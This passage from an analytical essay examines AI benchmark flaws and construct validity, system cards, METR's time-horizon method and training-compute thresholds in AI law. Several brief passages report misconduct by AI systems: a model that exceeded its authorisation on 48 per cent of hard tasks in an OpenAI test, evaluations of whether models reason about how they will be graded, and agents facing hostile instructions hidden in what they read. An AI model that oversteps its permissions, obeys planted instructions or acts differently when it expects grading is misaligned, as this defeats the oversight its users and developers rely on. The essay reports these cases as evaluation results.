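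The reviewers apparently missed many such questions. FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI tools for science, estimated in July 2025 that published research directly contradicted the official answers to 29 per cent of the text-only chemistry and biology questions, give or take 3.7 points. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, the reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to verify the answer fully. FutureHouse offered a smaller set of questions it had vetted.

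The criticism had little visible effect. Baack and colleagues found that more than 60 per cent of all mentions of the test in 2025 came after FutureHouse published its results. The test came out in late January, and roughly half of the rest of the year fell after the criticism, so developers mentioned the test at least as often after the criticism as before it. However, adoption of a new benchmark usually grows during its first year, so mentions might have risen even faster without the criticism.

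This was not necessarily careless. Chemistry makes up 7 per cent of the questions, and biology and medicine another 11 per cent. If 29 per cent of those had wrong answers, about 5 per cent of the whole test would be affected. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 25.3 per cent, 17 points more than the o1 model, and a few bad questions could not have produced a gap that size. The same errors become a serious problem as scores approach 95 per cent, because the remaining failures may then be due to errors in the answer key, which is roughly what happened with SWE-bench Verified.

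FutureHouse's estimate covers only two subjects, and the rest of the test may have more or fewer errors. *HLE-Verified* (2026), a later attempt to check and repair the test, classifies faults in the questions, the answers and the worked solutions separately. For instance, a question can lack the information needed to solve it, or its worked solution can contradict the official answer.

Many widely used benchmarks have known faults. Akhtar and colleagues found documented quality problems in 40 of the 60 benchmarks they examined. A company that keeps reporting a flawed benchmark can compare its score with everyone else's, and the errors hurt its rivals about as much as they hurt it. This is the closest a single benchmark comes to lock-in, but the lock-in is weak because a company can add a corrected version of the test to its announcement at any time.

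### Whether the tests measure what their names suggest

A benchmark can have correct answers and still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability or risk that its makers say it measures. Weak construct validity is harder to notice than saturation, because a test of the wrong ability may still separate models clearly.

Bean and colleagues, a team led from Oxford, carried out the largest review of this problem so far. They searched 46,114 papers from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024 and found 445 that introduced a language-model benchmark or substantially changed one. Twenty-nine experts then answered a standard set of questions about each. Of the 445 papers, 78.2 per cent defined what the benchmark was meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Some evidence that the benchmark measured the intended ability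 appeared in 53.4 per cent of the papers. Only 16 per cent used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models.

Oxford Internet Institute's *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (2025), the press release for the review, says that around half of the benchmarks tested abstract ideas without clearly defining them. The review itself supports the milder claim that most benchmark makers gave definitions, but other researchers could reasonably reject many of them, as with "harmlessness". The experts' judgements were also only moderately consistent. When two reviewers assessed the same 46 papers, their agreement was 0.52, where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. Most of the 445 benchmarks never appear in a company's announcement, so the review describes the available benchmarks better than the ones companies choose to report.

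Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept the 48 that gave usable rankings. The rankings from reasoning tests and knowledge tests agreed with each other about as well as rankings from tests of the same kind did. If reasoning tests measure reasoning, a model's rank on one should predict its rank on another reasoning test better than its rank on a knowledge test. The two kinds of test may be measuring the same thing, or some general ability may raise a model's scores on everything. They acknowledge that their main analysis does not separate these explanations.

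The way a test collects and marks answers also mattered. Some benchmarks are multiple choice, some require a short answer that matches the official one, and others use a second AI model to grade a longer answer. Desai and colleagues compared these formats across tests of reasoning, reading comprehension and refusing harmful requests. Benchmarks with the same format tended to rank models similarly, and sharing a format had about twice as strong an effect as testing the same ability. A company that reports five multiple-choice tests under five headings may therefore be giving readers less information than it seems.

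A test of social bias called BBQ illustrates the problem. One question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A prejudiced model might answer "John", but so might a model that is bad at reading. Desai and colleagues found that models' rankings on BBQ accuracy were closer to their rankings on reasoning tests than to their rankings on other bias tests. Yet BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new commercial model, normally in the system card, the longer technical document that comes with a release. None of the 231 benchmarks in the 2025 announcements themselves dealt with bias, harm or security.

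When a benchmark is saturated, the maker of the best model wants a new one because the scores no longer show its model's advantage. But a company whose model scores well on a poorly designed bias test has little to gain by replacing the test, and its customers cannot see the fault, whereas record buyers could hear the hiss on a 78.

### The form that outlasts each test

Most popular benchmarks are fixed sets of questions with known answers that a computer can mark, and companies report the result as one percentage. SWE-bench Pro consists of programming tasks with known solutions, like the benchmark it replaced. Humanity's Last Exam was designed to be much harder than MMLU, but it is also a long list of academic questions with short, checkable answers.

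Four of the 15 most popular benchmarks of 2025 consist entirely of mathematics problems, and at least five more include some. Baack and colleagues say that the five leading tests of general knowledge all focus heavily on science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM), but by their own count STEM subjects make up only 33 per cent of MMLU, while the humanities and social sciences make up 44 per cent. Their description does fit GPQA Diamond, where chemistry and physics account for 90 per cent of the questions. Mathematics accounts for about a tenth of the questions across the five tests. The emphasis on mathematics comes mainly from Humanity's Last Exam and from the separate mathematics competitions that companies also report.

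New benchmarks also reuse older material. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 42.6 per cent of benchmarks reused data from earlier benchmarks, and 38.2 per cent drew on human exams or other existing sources. Benchmarks that reuse questions inherit choices that made sense for the original test. For example, the organisers of AIME do not allow calculators, so they choose numbers that keep the arithmetic manageable. A model's AIME score is therefore poor evidence of how it handles awkward numbers, which a test designed for computers would have no reason to avoid. This is ordinary path dependence, and it persists even though AIME uses new problems every year.

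This does not mean that companies are stuck with this form. A mathematics problem usually has one right answer, which a computer can check instantly, while an essay on history needs a knowledgeable reader. Anyone who wanted to compare dozens of models cheaply might choose mathematics and exact answers again today. Low cost could also explain most of what Bean and colleagues found in their review, where 81.3 per cent of benchmarks used exact matching for at least some of the scoring and fewer than 10 per cent used complete tasks from the real world.

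Companies are using some alternatives. LiveCodeBench adds new problems over time, so models are less likely to have seen them in training. For OpenAI's GDPval, professionals write the tasks in private and trained reviewers grade the results, which OpenAI says takes a lot of resources. Baack and colleagues found that as 2025 went on, announcements mentioned mathematics, programming and general knowledge less often, and planning and the use of software tools more often. All 12 of the planning benchmarks dated from that year.

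So individual benchmarks are not locked in, since companies replace them within a few years, often because it suits their own interests. The general form, exact answers marked automatically, is more likely to be locked in, because a company that published only expert judgements of its model's work would drop out of the tables customers use to compare it with rivals. Nobody has measured how much this matters compared with the low cost of automatic marking. If AI models can mark open-ended work cheaply and companies still prefer exact answers, that would suggest habit and comparability matter more than cost. But AI graders would not solve the problem of validity. Among the benchmarks that Desai and colleagues compared, those with an AI grader mostly ranked models in a similar order, whatever ability they were supposed to measure.

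## Formats for reporting AI results

Reporting formats for AI results seem to be settling faster than the tests. A company can replace every benchmark in its next announcement and still present the results in the same kind of document. Developers publish documents descended from the model card, which researchers proposed in 2018. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has expanded its set of tasks twice since March 2025 but still reports results in the same unit.

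### From model cards to system cards

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that developers publish a one- or two-page document with every model they release. Its main concern was errors that an overall score hides. Suppose a face-recognition system correctly identifies 98 per cent of photographs of one group and 68 per cent of another, and nine tenths of the test photographs show the first group. Its overall accuracy is 95 per cent. A buyer who sees only that figure won't know that the system fails on nearly a third of the photographs of the second group.

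The proposed card had nine parts. The first gave details of the model, such as its developer and version, and the second described its intended uses and those the developer advised against. The next four covered the factors that might affect performance, the metrics, the evaluation data and the training data. The seventh, quantitative analyses, broke down the results by group and by combinations of groups, such as age and sex together. The eighth covered ethical considerations, and the ninth gave caveats and recommendations.

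Mitchell and colleagues offered this list as a starting point for developers to adapt. They also accepted that companies would keep some training methods secret and might be unable to describe their training data. This flexibility probably made the model card easier to adopt, but it also let a company publish one without revealing much.

Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models, provides a tool for creating model cards. *What's documented in AI?*, an analysis of 32,000 cards, found that they had a moderate effect on how often people downloaded a model, which gave developers a reason to write one even if others didn't. *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (2023) adapted the format to the documentation requirements in a draft of the European Union's AI Act and moved the information about data to a separate card.

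The system cards that accompany leading models in 2026 are far longer and cover more than the model itself. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 is 319 pages long. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a single model in two configurations. The Fable configuration has additional safeguards that stop it from performing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity.

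Within one company, the format is fairly stable. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) concentrates on what is new because he has already reviewed so many system cards. His review follows the numbered chapters of Anthropic's November card, from training and dangerous capabilities to cybersecurity, harmlessness and the safety of agents (models that carry out tasks using software tools). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and the company's summary of it cover several of the same subjects but use different tests.

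| Subject | Anthropic, November 2026 | OpenAI, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | A chapter on safeguards and harmlessness | Comparisons with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, including age limits for users under 18 |
| Agents | Influence campaigns, and hostile instructions hidden in material the agent reads | Requests for help with fraud or planning violent attacks |
| Alignment | Changes since the previous risk assessment | Whether good behaviour carries over to new situations, and whether the model reasons about how it will be graded |

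None of these subjects had its own section in the 2018 card. The idea of a card has lasted, but the breakdown by group, the main point of the original proposal, has become a minor item, and a BBQ score is often the only bias result.

Readers can compare companies most easily when an outside organisation has tested their models in the same way. For example, OpenAI's launch page quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, who calls GPT-6 Astra the best model the foundation has ever tested. Other results compare a company only with its own earlier work. OpenAI reports that Astra responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic presents its alignment risk as a change from its previous assessment. These results are harder to compare across companies, because a company that cut a type of failure from 20 per cent to 10 and one that cut it from 4 per cent to 2 can both report halving it.

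Reporting results as percentages doesn't make them comparable between companies if only one company uses the test. OpenAI, for example, built a new test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond what it was authorised to do. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards that protect its public version, did so 48 per cent of the time, while Astra did so 0 per cent of the time. The improvement is large, but readers need the number of attempts to judge the zero. If a model had no failures in 50 attempts, its true failure rate could still be about 6 per cent, compared with about 0.6 per cent after 500 attempts.

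Readers also need to know whether the test resembles the model's training. Six days after publishing the Astra card, OpenAI revised it to clarify which of its alignment tests it had built after training, and to warn that observing no failures does not show the model is reliable in other settings. Both additions were useful and should have been in the first version.

### The EU's Model Documentation Form

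State laws in the United States require some developers to publish safety information. The European Union has gone further by issuing a form for documenting models. The first transparency measure in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) includes a Model Documentation Form, on which a company can record the information that Article 53 of the AI Act requires.

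Companies can choose whether to sign the code, but they must still meet the legal duties. *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Hill, 2025) reports that these duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and that enforcement starts a year later for new models and two years later for existing ones. The European Commission presents the code as a way for companies to demonstrate compliance. A company can use its own format instead, but then has to show that nothing is missing. The law may therefore make the code's form common even if companies gain nothing from using the same one as their competitors.

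The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* has columns for the EU's AI Office, national authorities and downstream providers, the companies that build the model into their own products. Crosses in these columns show who should receive each item. Model developers should give downstream providers their information without waiting for a request. The AI Office and national authorities receive theirs only after the AI Office asks for it and states the legal basis and purpose.

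The form has no column for the public, so it could become the normal way to inform officials and business customers while public system cards continue to vary. It is official but not strictly a formal standard, because it did not come from a standards body. Nearly 1,000 participants helped develop the code, so the form was not one person's accidental choice either. A company can fill in the form and write a system card from the same records, so using both formats takes far less work than moving freight between two railway gauges. The bigger risk is that companies collect only the information the form requires and later find it hard to supply anything else.

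### How METR fits the time horizon

METR's time horizon is a convention for reporting a model's ability as a single number. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50 per cent horizon as the length of task, measured by the time human experts need, at which a model has an even chance of success. A model with a four-hour horizon may finish a four-hour task in much less than four hours, or fail at it.

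To measure the human times, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as quickly as they can. If several people succeed, it takes the geometric mean of their times. For two people who need one hour and four hours, that is the square root of 1 × 4, or two hours, whereas the ordinary average would be two and a half. For some tasks METR has no reliable human times and uses estimates. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a falling S-shaped curve, the logistic curve, to the results:

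*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(*b* × log₂(*t*/*h*)))

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time a human takes to do the task, *h* is the 50 per cent horizon, and *b* is the slope, which sets how steeply *p* falls each time *t* doubles.

Suppose the slope is 0.6 and the 50 per cent horizon is four hours. On a four-hour task the odds of success are 1 to 1. Halving the length of the task multiplies the odds by e^0.6, or about 1.82. An 80 per cent chance means odds of 4 to 1, which takes about 2.3 halvings, because 1.82^2.3 is about 4. The task must therefore be about a fifth as long, so the 80 per cent horizon is about 48 minutes.

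Real results are close to this. The forum post *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), citing METR's report on GPT-5, gives horizons of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 per cent and 25 minutes at 80 per cent. The ratio is about 5.5, which implies a slope of 0.56.

If the slope stays at 0.6, a later model with a 50 per cent horizon of eight hours will have an 80 per cent horizon of about 97 minutes. Both horizons have doubled, so both give the same doubling time. But if the slope falls to 0.5 over the same period, the 80 per cent horizon rises only from 48 to 70 minutes, and progress looks much slower to someone who needs reliable work.

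### Why 50 per cent

The choice of 50 per cent makes statistical sense because the slope drops out of the formula at that level, so a mistake in estimating the slope does not change the horizon. At higher levels the same mistake matters a great deal, as the table shows for a model with a four-hour horizon.

| Chance of success | Horizon if the slope is 0.6 | Horizon if the slope is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
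| 50% | 4 hours | 4 hours |
| 80% | 48 minutes | 35 minutes |
| 95% | 8 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 99% | 71 seconds | 25 seconds |

In a note on the method's limitations, METR (2026) says that measuring a 99 per cent horizon would take many more tasks, and very short ones. Each range of task lengths would need about 300 highly varied tasks, and a model that succeeded 99 per cent of the time would still fail only about three of them. If 2 per cent of the tasks were faulty and impossible to complete, no model could score above 98 per cent, so every model's 99 per cent horizon would be zero.

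These reasons concern measurement, and they suit METR's purpose of estimating how fast AI is improving. They have little to do with whether someone should give a task to a model. According to the same note, some work is worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98 per cent of the time.

METR also publishes the 80 per cent horizon, and expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend because the 50 and 80 per cent trends are so alike. The similarity is weaker evidence than it looks, because METR reads both numbers off the same two-parameter curve. If a model improves only on very long tasks, the fitted curve becomes flatter, and the 80 per cent horizon can fall even though the model is no worse at short tasks. In a note, one of the method's main developers calls the 80 per cent figure "kind of an afterthought" and says he would prefer a more flexible curve for anyone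 with enough tasks to fit one.

The percentage can also change which model ranks first. Before GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 had the longest 50 per cent horizon in the figures that tdo quotes, at 1 hour 50 minutes, compared with 1 hour 32 minutes for OpenAI's o3. At 80 per cent, o3 and Claude Opus 4 tied for first at 20 minutes. These differences are too small to show which model was better, but they could easily change which one is named as the leader in a headline.

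### What METR has changed

METR's error bars are wide. It estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, so the upper end is about 11 times the lower.

The main difficulty is a shortage of long tasks. In January, METR (2026) increased their number from 14 to 31, but people had completed only five of the 31 under timed conditions. The next month, a METR (2026) progress report called the expanded set nearly saturated. With so few hard tasks left, the results came to depend more on details of the analysis. When METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, recent models' 50 per cent horizons fell by up to 20 per cent, while earlier models' horizons changed less. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks.

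Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. He found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and tasks that take about 30. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-5's 80 per cent horizon, 25 minutes, is also within the 2-to-30-minute range, so a small change in its success rate could move the horizon a long way.

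The human times are another source of error. METR ignores failed human attempts when it averages the times, partly because people often fail for irrelevant reasons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that accounting for these attempts raises the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent, but changes the doubling time by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. The analysis did not test whether METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, which could bias the doubling time too.

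The trend also depends on the period measured. METR's January note gives a long-run doubling time of six or seven months, but it also reports that horizons had grown about sixfold in the previous nine months, which is a doubling about every three and a half months. METR has estimated the lengths of most of its longer tasks, so a consistent error in those estimates could make the recent acceleration look larger or smaller than it was.

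METR's latest method also includes tasks that a computer can't mark. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published it on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, with an appendix of diagnostics for the time horizon. Fithian had recommended in October that people read horizons alongside such diagnostics. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the update adds tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, and others that require judgement. In one of these, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

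METR had a famous chart and good reason to protect it, but still added work that is slow and expensive to grade, which is evidence against lock-in. It also uses evidence besides the chart when it assesses a new model. In its summary for the system card of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) judged the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results. It based this judgement mainly on one task, the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, and on information from Anthropic. METR discloses that Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR approved the final version, which matters to readers who treat the evaluation as independent.

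### Which conventions matter

Some of these conventions are harmless. The chapter on cybersecurity could come before or after the one on harmful requests. METR could have chosen a 60 per cent success rate instead of 50, which would turn a four-hour horizon into one of about two and a half hours. As long as every model's curve has the same slope, all the horizons would shrink in the same proportion and the doubling time would stay the same. Using the ordinary average of human times would increase estimated task lengths by about 25 per cent, which also wouldn't matter if METR used one method throughout.

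Leaving out the kind of task, as the phrase "a four-hour horizon" does, is much more serious. METR has found that horizons for using a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and research tasks. METR's tasks are also self-contained, so they resemble work for a new hire more than the daily work of someone who knows a project well.

Two figures reported in hours can differ greatly. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons that people had extrapolated from another index of AI capability with models' performance on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80 per cent success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. This gap is a good reason not to use the extrapolated horizons to predict what a model will do in an office. It does not show that METR measured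 its own tasks wrongly, since the longer horizons were other people's extrapolations and the work was different.

METR publishes time horizons at two success rates, along with its analysis code and raw data, so anyone who dislikes one of its conventions can try another. Outsiders can't do that with a private safety test in a system card. The simplest remedy would be for several companies to let the same outside evaluator run the same safety tests on their models and publish the results. But a company that compares each model only with its own previous one can report progress at almost every release, and it has little reason to join a comparison it might lose.

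## Training-compute thresholds in AI law

A company cannot drop a threshold written into law the way it can drop a benchmark. Since 2023 the US government, three American states and the European Union have used training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, to decide which AI models need special oversight. The American texts all set the threshold at 10^26 operations. Like 78 rpm, this was an early number that later adopters copied.

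### How to count the operations

Taha Research Platform's *Scaling Laws as Governance Clocks* gives the usual estimate of training compute as 6 × *N* × *D*, where *N* is the number of parameters, or weights, and *D* is the number of training tokens, which are words or parts of words. The 6 comes from about two operations per parameter to process each token (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out how the parameter should change.

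OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which took about 3.2 × 10^23 operations. Training a model with a trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens would take 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13, or 1.02 × 10^26, operations, just over the American threshold. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, *N* is the number used.

Heim and Koessler (2024) estimate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that the hardware for 10^26 operations would cost about $70 million. That is enough to rent 20,000 chips for about 81 days at an optimistic price of $1.80 per chip per hour.

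The threshold is the total number of operations used in training, but people often mistake it for a speed. Even *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the American think tank CSIS, expands FLOP, the unit used in the laws, as floating-point operations "per second". A limit on operations per second would apply to the computer's speed, however long it ran.

### How 10^26 spread

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 introduced a training-compute threshold into American policy in October 2023. Companies had to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations" and share the results of their safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. The order told the Secretary of Commerce to define the technical conditions for reporting and update them regularly, and both thresholds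 applied only until the Secretary did so. Nobody had replaced them when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

By then state bills had adopted the 10^26 threshold, which CSIS says they took from the order. California's SB 1047 combined it with a training cost of more than $100 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in September 2024, partly because it singled out the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold. New York kept it when it overhauled its RAISE Act in 2026. On 6 July 2026 Illinois became the third state to pass such a law, SB 315, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). All three laws require developers to publish safety information and report serious incidents.

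The states copied the order's wording as well as its number. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the same definition in all three laws, including the phrase about integer or floating-point operations. All three also apply their heavier duties only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. According to a California Assembly analysis of SB 53, a committee added a $100 million revenue threshold to spare small start-ups. A later Assembly analysis shows that amendments had raised it to $500 million by September 2025. New York and Illinois then adopted the higher figure.

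The biology threshold did not spread in the same way, although it came from the same sentence of the order. Heim and Koessler doubted that it made sense, because specialised biological models need about a hundredth of the compute that general ones do, and the quality of their data matters more.

A state that copies an existing definition gets one that companies have already prepared for, which is a form of increasing returns to adoption. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that OpenAI described the three laws as the beginnings of "a de facto national framework". On the day the Illinois House passed its bill, OpenAI published a governance framework designed to fit all three. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* gives a related reason to copy, arguing that developers would have to follow a dozen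 different sets of rules if five or ten more states wrote their own definitions.

That argument is stronger for the definition of training compute than for the threshold itself. If states disagree about which operations count, a company has to keep several sets of records. But once it has a total, it can compare that total with ten different limits almost as easily as with one. Different thresholds would cause far less trouble than different railway gauges, so a state gains little by matching the thresholds of other states.

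### Why these numbers

Executive Order 14110 gives no reason for its threshold of 10^26 operations. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024), a critique of rules based on model size, is only partly right to call the number arbitrary. It lists outside estimates of 2.2 × 10^25 operations for GPT-4 and 5 × 10^25 for Google's Gemini 1.5. Heim and Koessler say the order's thresholds were meant to capture future models, and they found no model officially reported above 10^26 by July 2024. A government that wanted notice of the next generation of models without regulating the current one could have chosen anything from about 6 × 10^25 to a few times 10^26.

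The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", including any whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. By most estimates this threshold covered GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, so the EU regulated models that already existed. The difference between 10^25 and 10^26 therefore reflects different policy aims.

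Policymakers seem to think about compute in powers of ten, though nothing about AI risk makes 10^25 a more natural limit than 4 × 10^25. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI. Four of them would cap total training compute, at 10^24, 10^25, 10^27 and 10^27.

Rounding had a fairly small effect at first. Heim and Koessler report that the compute used to train notable models was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, the largest training runs take six months to grow from 5 × 10^25 to 10^26, so choosing a round number shifted the start of oversight by months. The choice of exponent had a larger effect, because growing from 10^25 to 10^26 takes about 20 months.

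### The case for compute

Heim and Koessler defend using compute as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, though they accept that it is only "a very crude proxy for risk". More compute usually means lower loss, which is a model's error in predicting text. Lower loss usually goes with greater abilities, and a more able model can usually do more damage. None of these links is exact, and risk also depends on who wants to misuse a model and how well society can defend itself.

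The advantages of compute thresholds are mostly practical. A developer can calculate compute before training begins, because it has to plan the size of the model and the dataset. A law can therefore require protection against theft during training. Cloud providers don't need to see the model to confirm how many chips a customer used. And since compute costs money, a high threshold leaves out universities and small firms.

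Compute is also hard to game. If the law set a limit on a benchmark score, a company might stay below it by training its model to do slightly worse on that benchmark, with little effect on the model's other abilities. But with a given training method, using less compute produces a weaker model.

Other laws use crude filters too. The EU's Digital Services Act places extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A platform with 44 million may be just as harmful, but users are easy to count and the threshold covers most of the platforms that matter.

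The EU's AI Act follows this approach fairly closely. A model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations is presumed to pose systemic risk. Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, but may argue that the model poses no such risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

The American states define a "frontier model" partly by the 10^26 threshold, so a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations does not qualify, whatever it can do. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which predates the governor's signature, shows the consequences most clearly. It gives a developer 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control that kills or injures someone, if a frontier model is involved. For other general-purpose models, it only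 encourages a report.

### How the number goes out of date

Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines results from many benchmarks to place models on a single scale of capability, even if they were not tested on the same benchmarks. It estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. The table applies that rate to a model that needs 10^26 operations today. The costs use Heim and Koessler's figure of $70 million and leave out any fall in chip prices.

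| Years from now | Operations for the same capability | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | $70 million |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | $12 million |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | $1.9 million |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | $320,000 |

After about 15 months, a developer could match the model with less compute than even the EU's threshold. After two years, it would take 2.8 × 10^24 operations, less than 3 per cent of the original amount. If efficiency improved only threefold a year, the two-year figure would be 1.1 × 10^25, still just above the EU's threshold but well below the American one.

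Compute thresholds can also miss models made by distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a larger one. Training a student model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^24 operations, even if its teacher took more than 10^26. To address distillation, New York's original act covered smaller models that cost at least $5 million to build. In his essay *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who campaigns for limits on AI, suggests adding the teacher's training compute to the student's. In this example, that would put the student over 10^26 as well.

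A training threshold also does not count the compute a model uses when people run it. A model answers some questions better if it reasons at length first. A trillion-parameter model needs roughly two trillion operations to produce one token, so a million tokens of reasoning take about 2 × 10^18 operations. A company could generate 50 million answers of that length before using as much compute as a training run of 10^26 operations. Some of the proposals compared in *How to Catch a GPU* therefore limit operations per second as well.

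The opposite problem is that more and more models cross a fixed threshold as the largest training runs grow. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) counted about 30 public models above 10^25 and two above 10^26 in April 2025. Their median forecasts for the end of 2028 were 165 and 81, with a 90 per cent range of 45 to 148 for the higher threshold. Epoch AI likewise concluded that regulators would have to cope with a large number of models or raise their thresholds over time.

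A government can't use a single threshold for long both to catch every model with a certain dangerous ability and to watch only the few most advanced developers. It should lower the threshold as training becomes more efficient if it wants the first, and raise it as developers use more compute if it wants the second.

### Anthropic's figures

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer reports that most of the Claude models the company released that year fell below the American threshold of 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier (Kaplan, 2026). He adds that public estimates of their compute have typically been too high.

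The total includes reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model learns from feedback on its attempts at tasks. The forum user backslashN (2026) reports this in *backslashN's Shortform*, citing a clarification that Sam McCandlish of Anthropic posted on Twitter. It matters for the law because the Illinois bill and California Legislature's *CA SB53* both count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. Heim and Koessler had recommended counting only the original run, so that developers wouldn't have to recalculate every time they adjusted a model. The states' rule looks better now that the later stages make up so much of training.

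By Anthropic's account, then, most of its 2026 models are not frontier models under these laws. The company itself can still be covered, because the Illinois bill treats a developer as a frontier developer if even one of its models is above the threshold. But the duty to publish a report before release applies only to frontier models, so Anthropic's system cards for its other models are voluntary under these laws.

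Kaplan's statement is about most models, not all. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thinks it is consistent with the Mythos and Fable models, and probably Claude Opus 5.5, having used more than 10^26 operations. If he is right, the threshold still covers Anthropic's most powerful models but not those just behind them. That would be tolerable for a first filter, although the threshold will miss more of the powerful models if efficiency keeps improving. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

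The disclosure also weakens Kumar and Manning's forecast, which started from public estimates. If other companies' models also used less compute than outsiders think, fewer of them have crossed the American threshold of 10^26 operations, and the American laws are more likely to cover too few models than too many. The effect on the EU's law is less clear, because a model can use considerably less than 10^26 operations and still exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25.

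backslashN is more worried about international agreements. Several proposals depend on inspectors monitoring every cluster of chips large enough to train a dangerous model. If companies can train leading models with less than 10^26 operations, smaller clusters become dangerous sooner, and inspectors would have many more of them to find.

### Who can change the threshold

Every one of these texts anticipates that the definition may need revising, but they give the job to different people.

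| Text | Threshold | Who can revise it |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | 10^26 | The Secretary of Commerce, regularly |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | 10^26 | A state agency, by yearly regulations from 2027 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | The legislature, after yearly recommendations from 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | The legislature, after yearly reports from 2029 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | The European Commission, by delegated act |

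California's compute threshold became harder to change between *SB 1047* and SB 53. Under SB 1047, the state's Government Operations Agency would have updated the definition itself, subject to approval by a new board. An early version of SB 53 let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the bill covered. The September 2025 analysis shows that amendments removed this power and told the California Department of Technology to send recommendations to the legislature instead. Changing the threshold from 10^26 now requires a new act.

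This arrangement is defensible because the definition decides who has to obey the law, and legislators may not want an official to widen it alone. Companies also need to know the rules before they spend $70 million on a training run. But the arrangement makes the definition harder to change for reasons unrelated to technology. A legislature may take a year or more to change a few characters in a statute, even when the edit is technically trivial.

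The department's first report is due by 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. The law firm Orrick, in *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), explained the yearly review as a response to "scope creep", in which more and more developers would cross the threshold. Anthropic's figures raise the opposite problem for the department.

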